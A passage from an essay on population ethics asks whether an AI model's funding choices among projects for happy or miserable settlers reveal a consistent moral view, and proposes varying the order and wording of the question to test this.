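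A model with these attitudes would presumably refuse to push the 50 people down to −40. But Owen, Marianne and Joanne could all endorse impartial beneficence, because they disagree about whether to create people, not about whether to care for strangers. Advice about charity doesn't distinguish between their views either. Chatbots often recommend global health charities when asked where they would give money, though changes in the wording can alter the answer. Saving a child's life appeals to people with very different views about whether to create children.

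A more direct test would give a model the three projects, vary the number of settlers and the share who are miserable, and see whether its choices fit any of the views. The test would also have to vary the order of the projects and the wording of the question. If the model funded Settle when the description began with the happy settlers and Relieve when it began with the miserable ones, its first answer would be a poor substitute for asking Vera.
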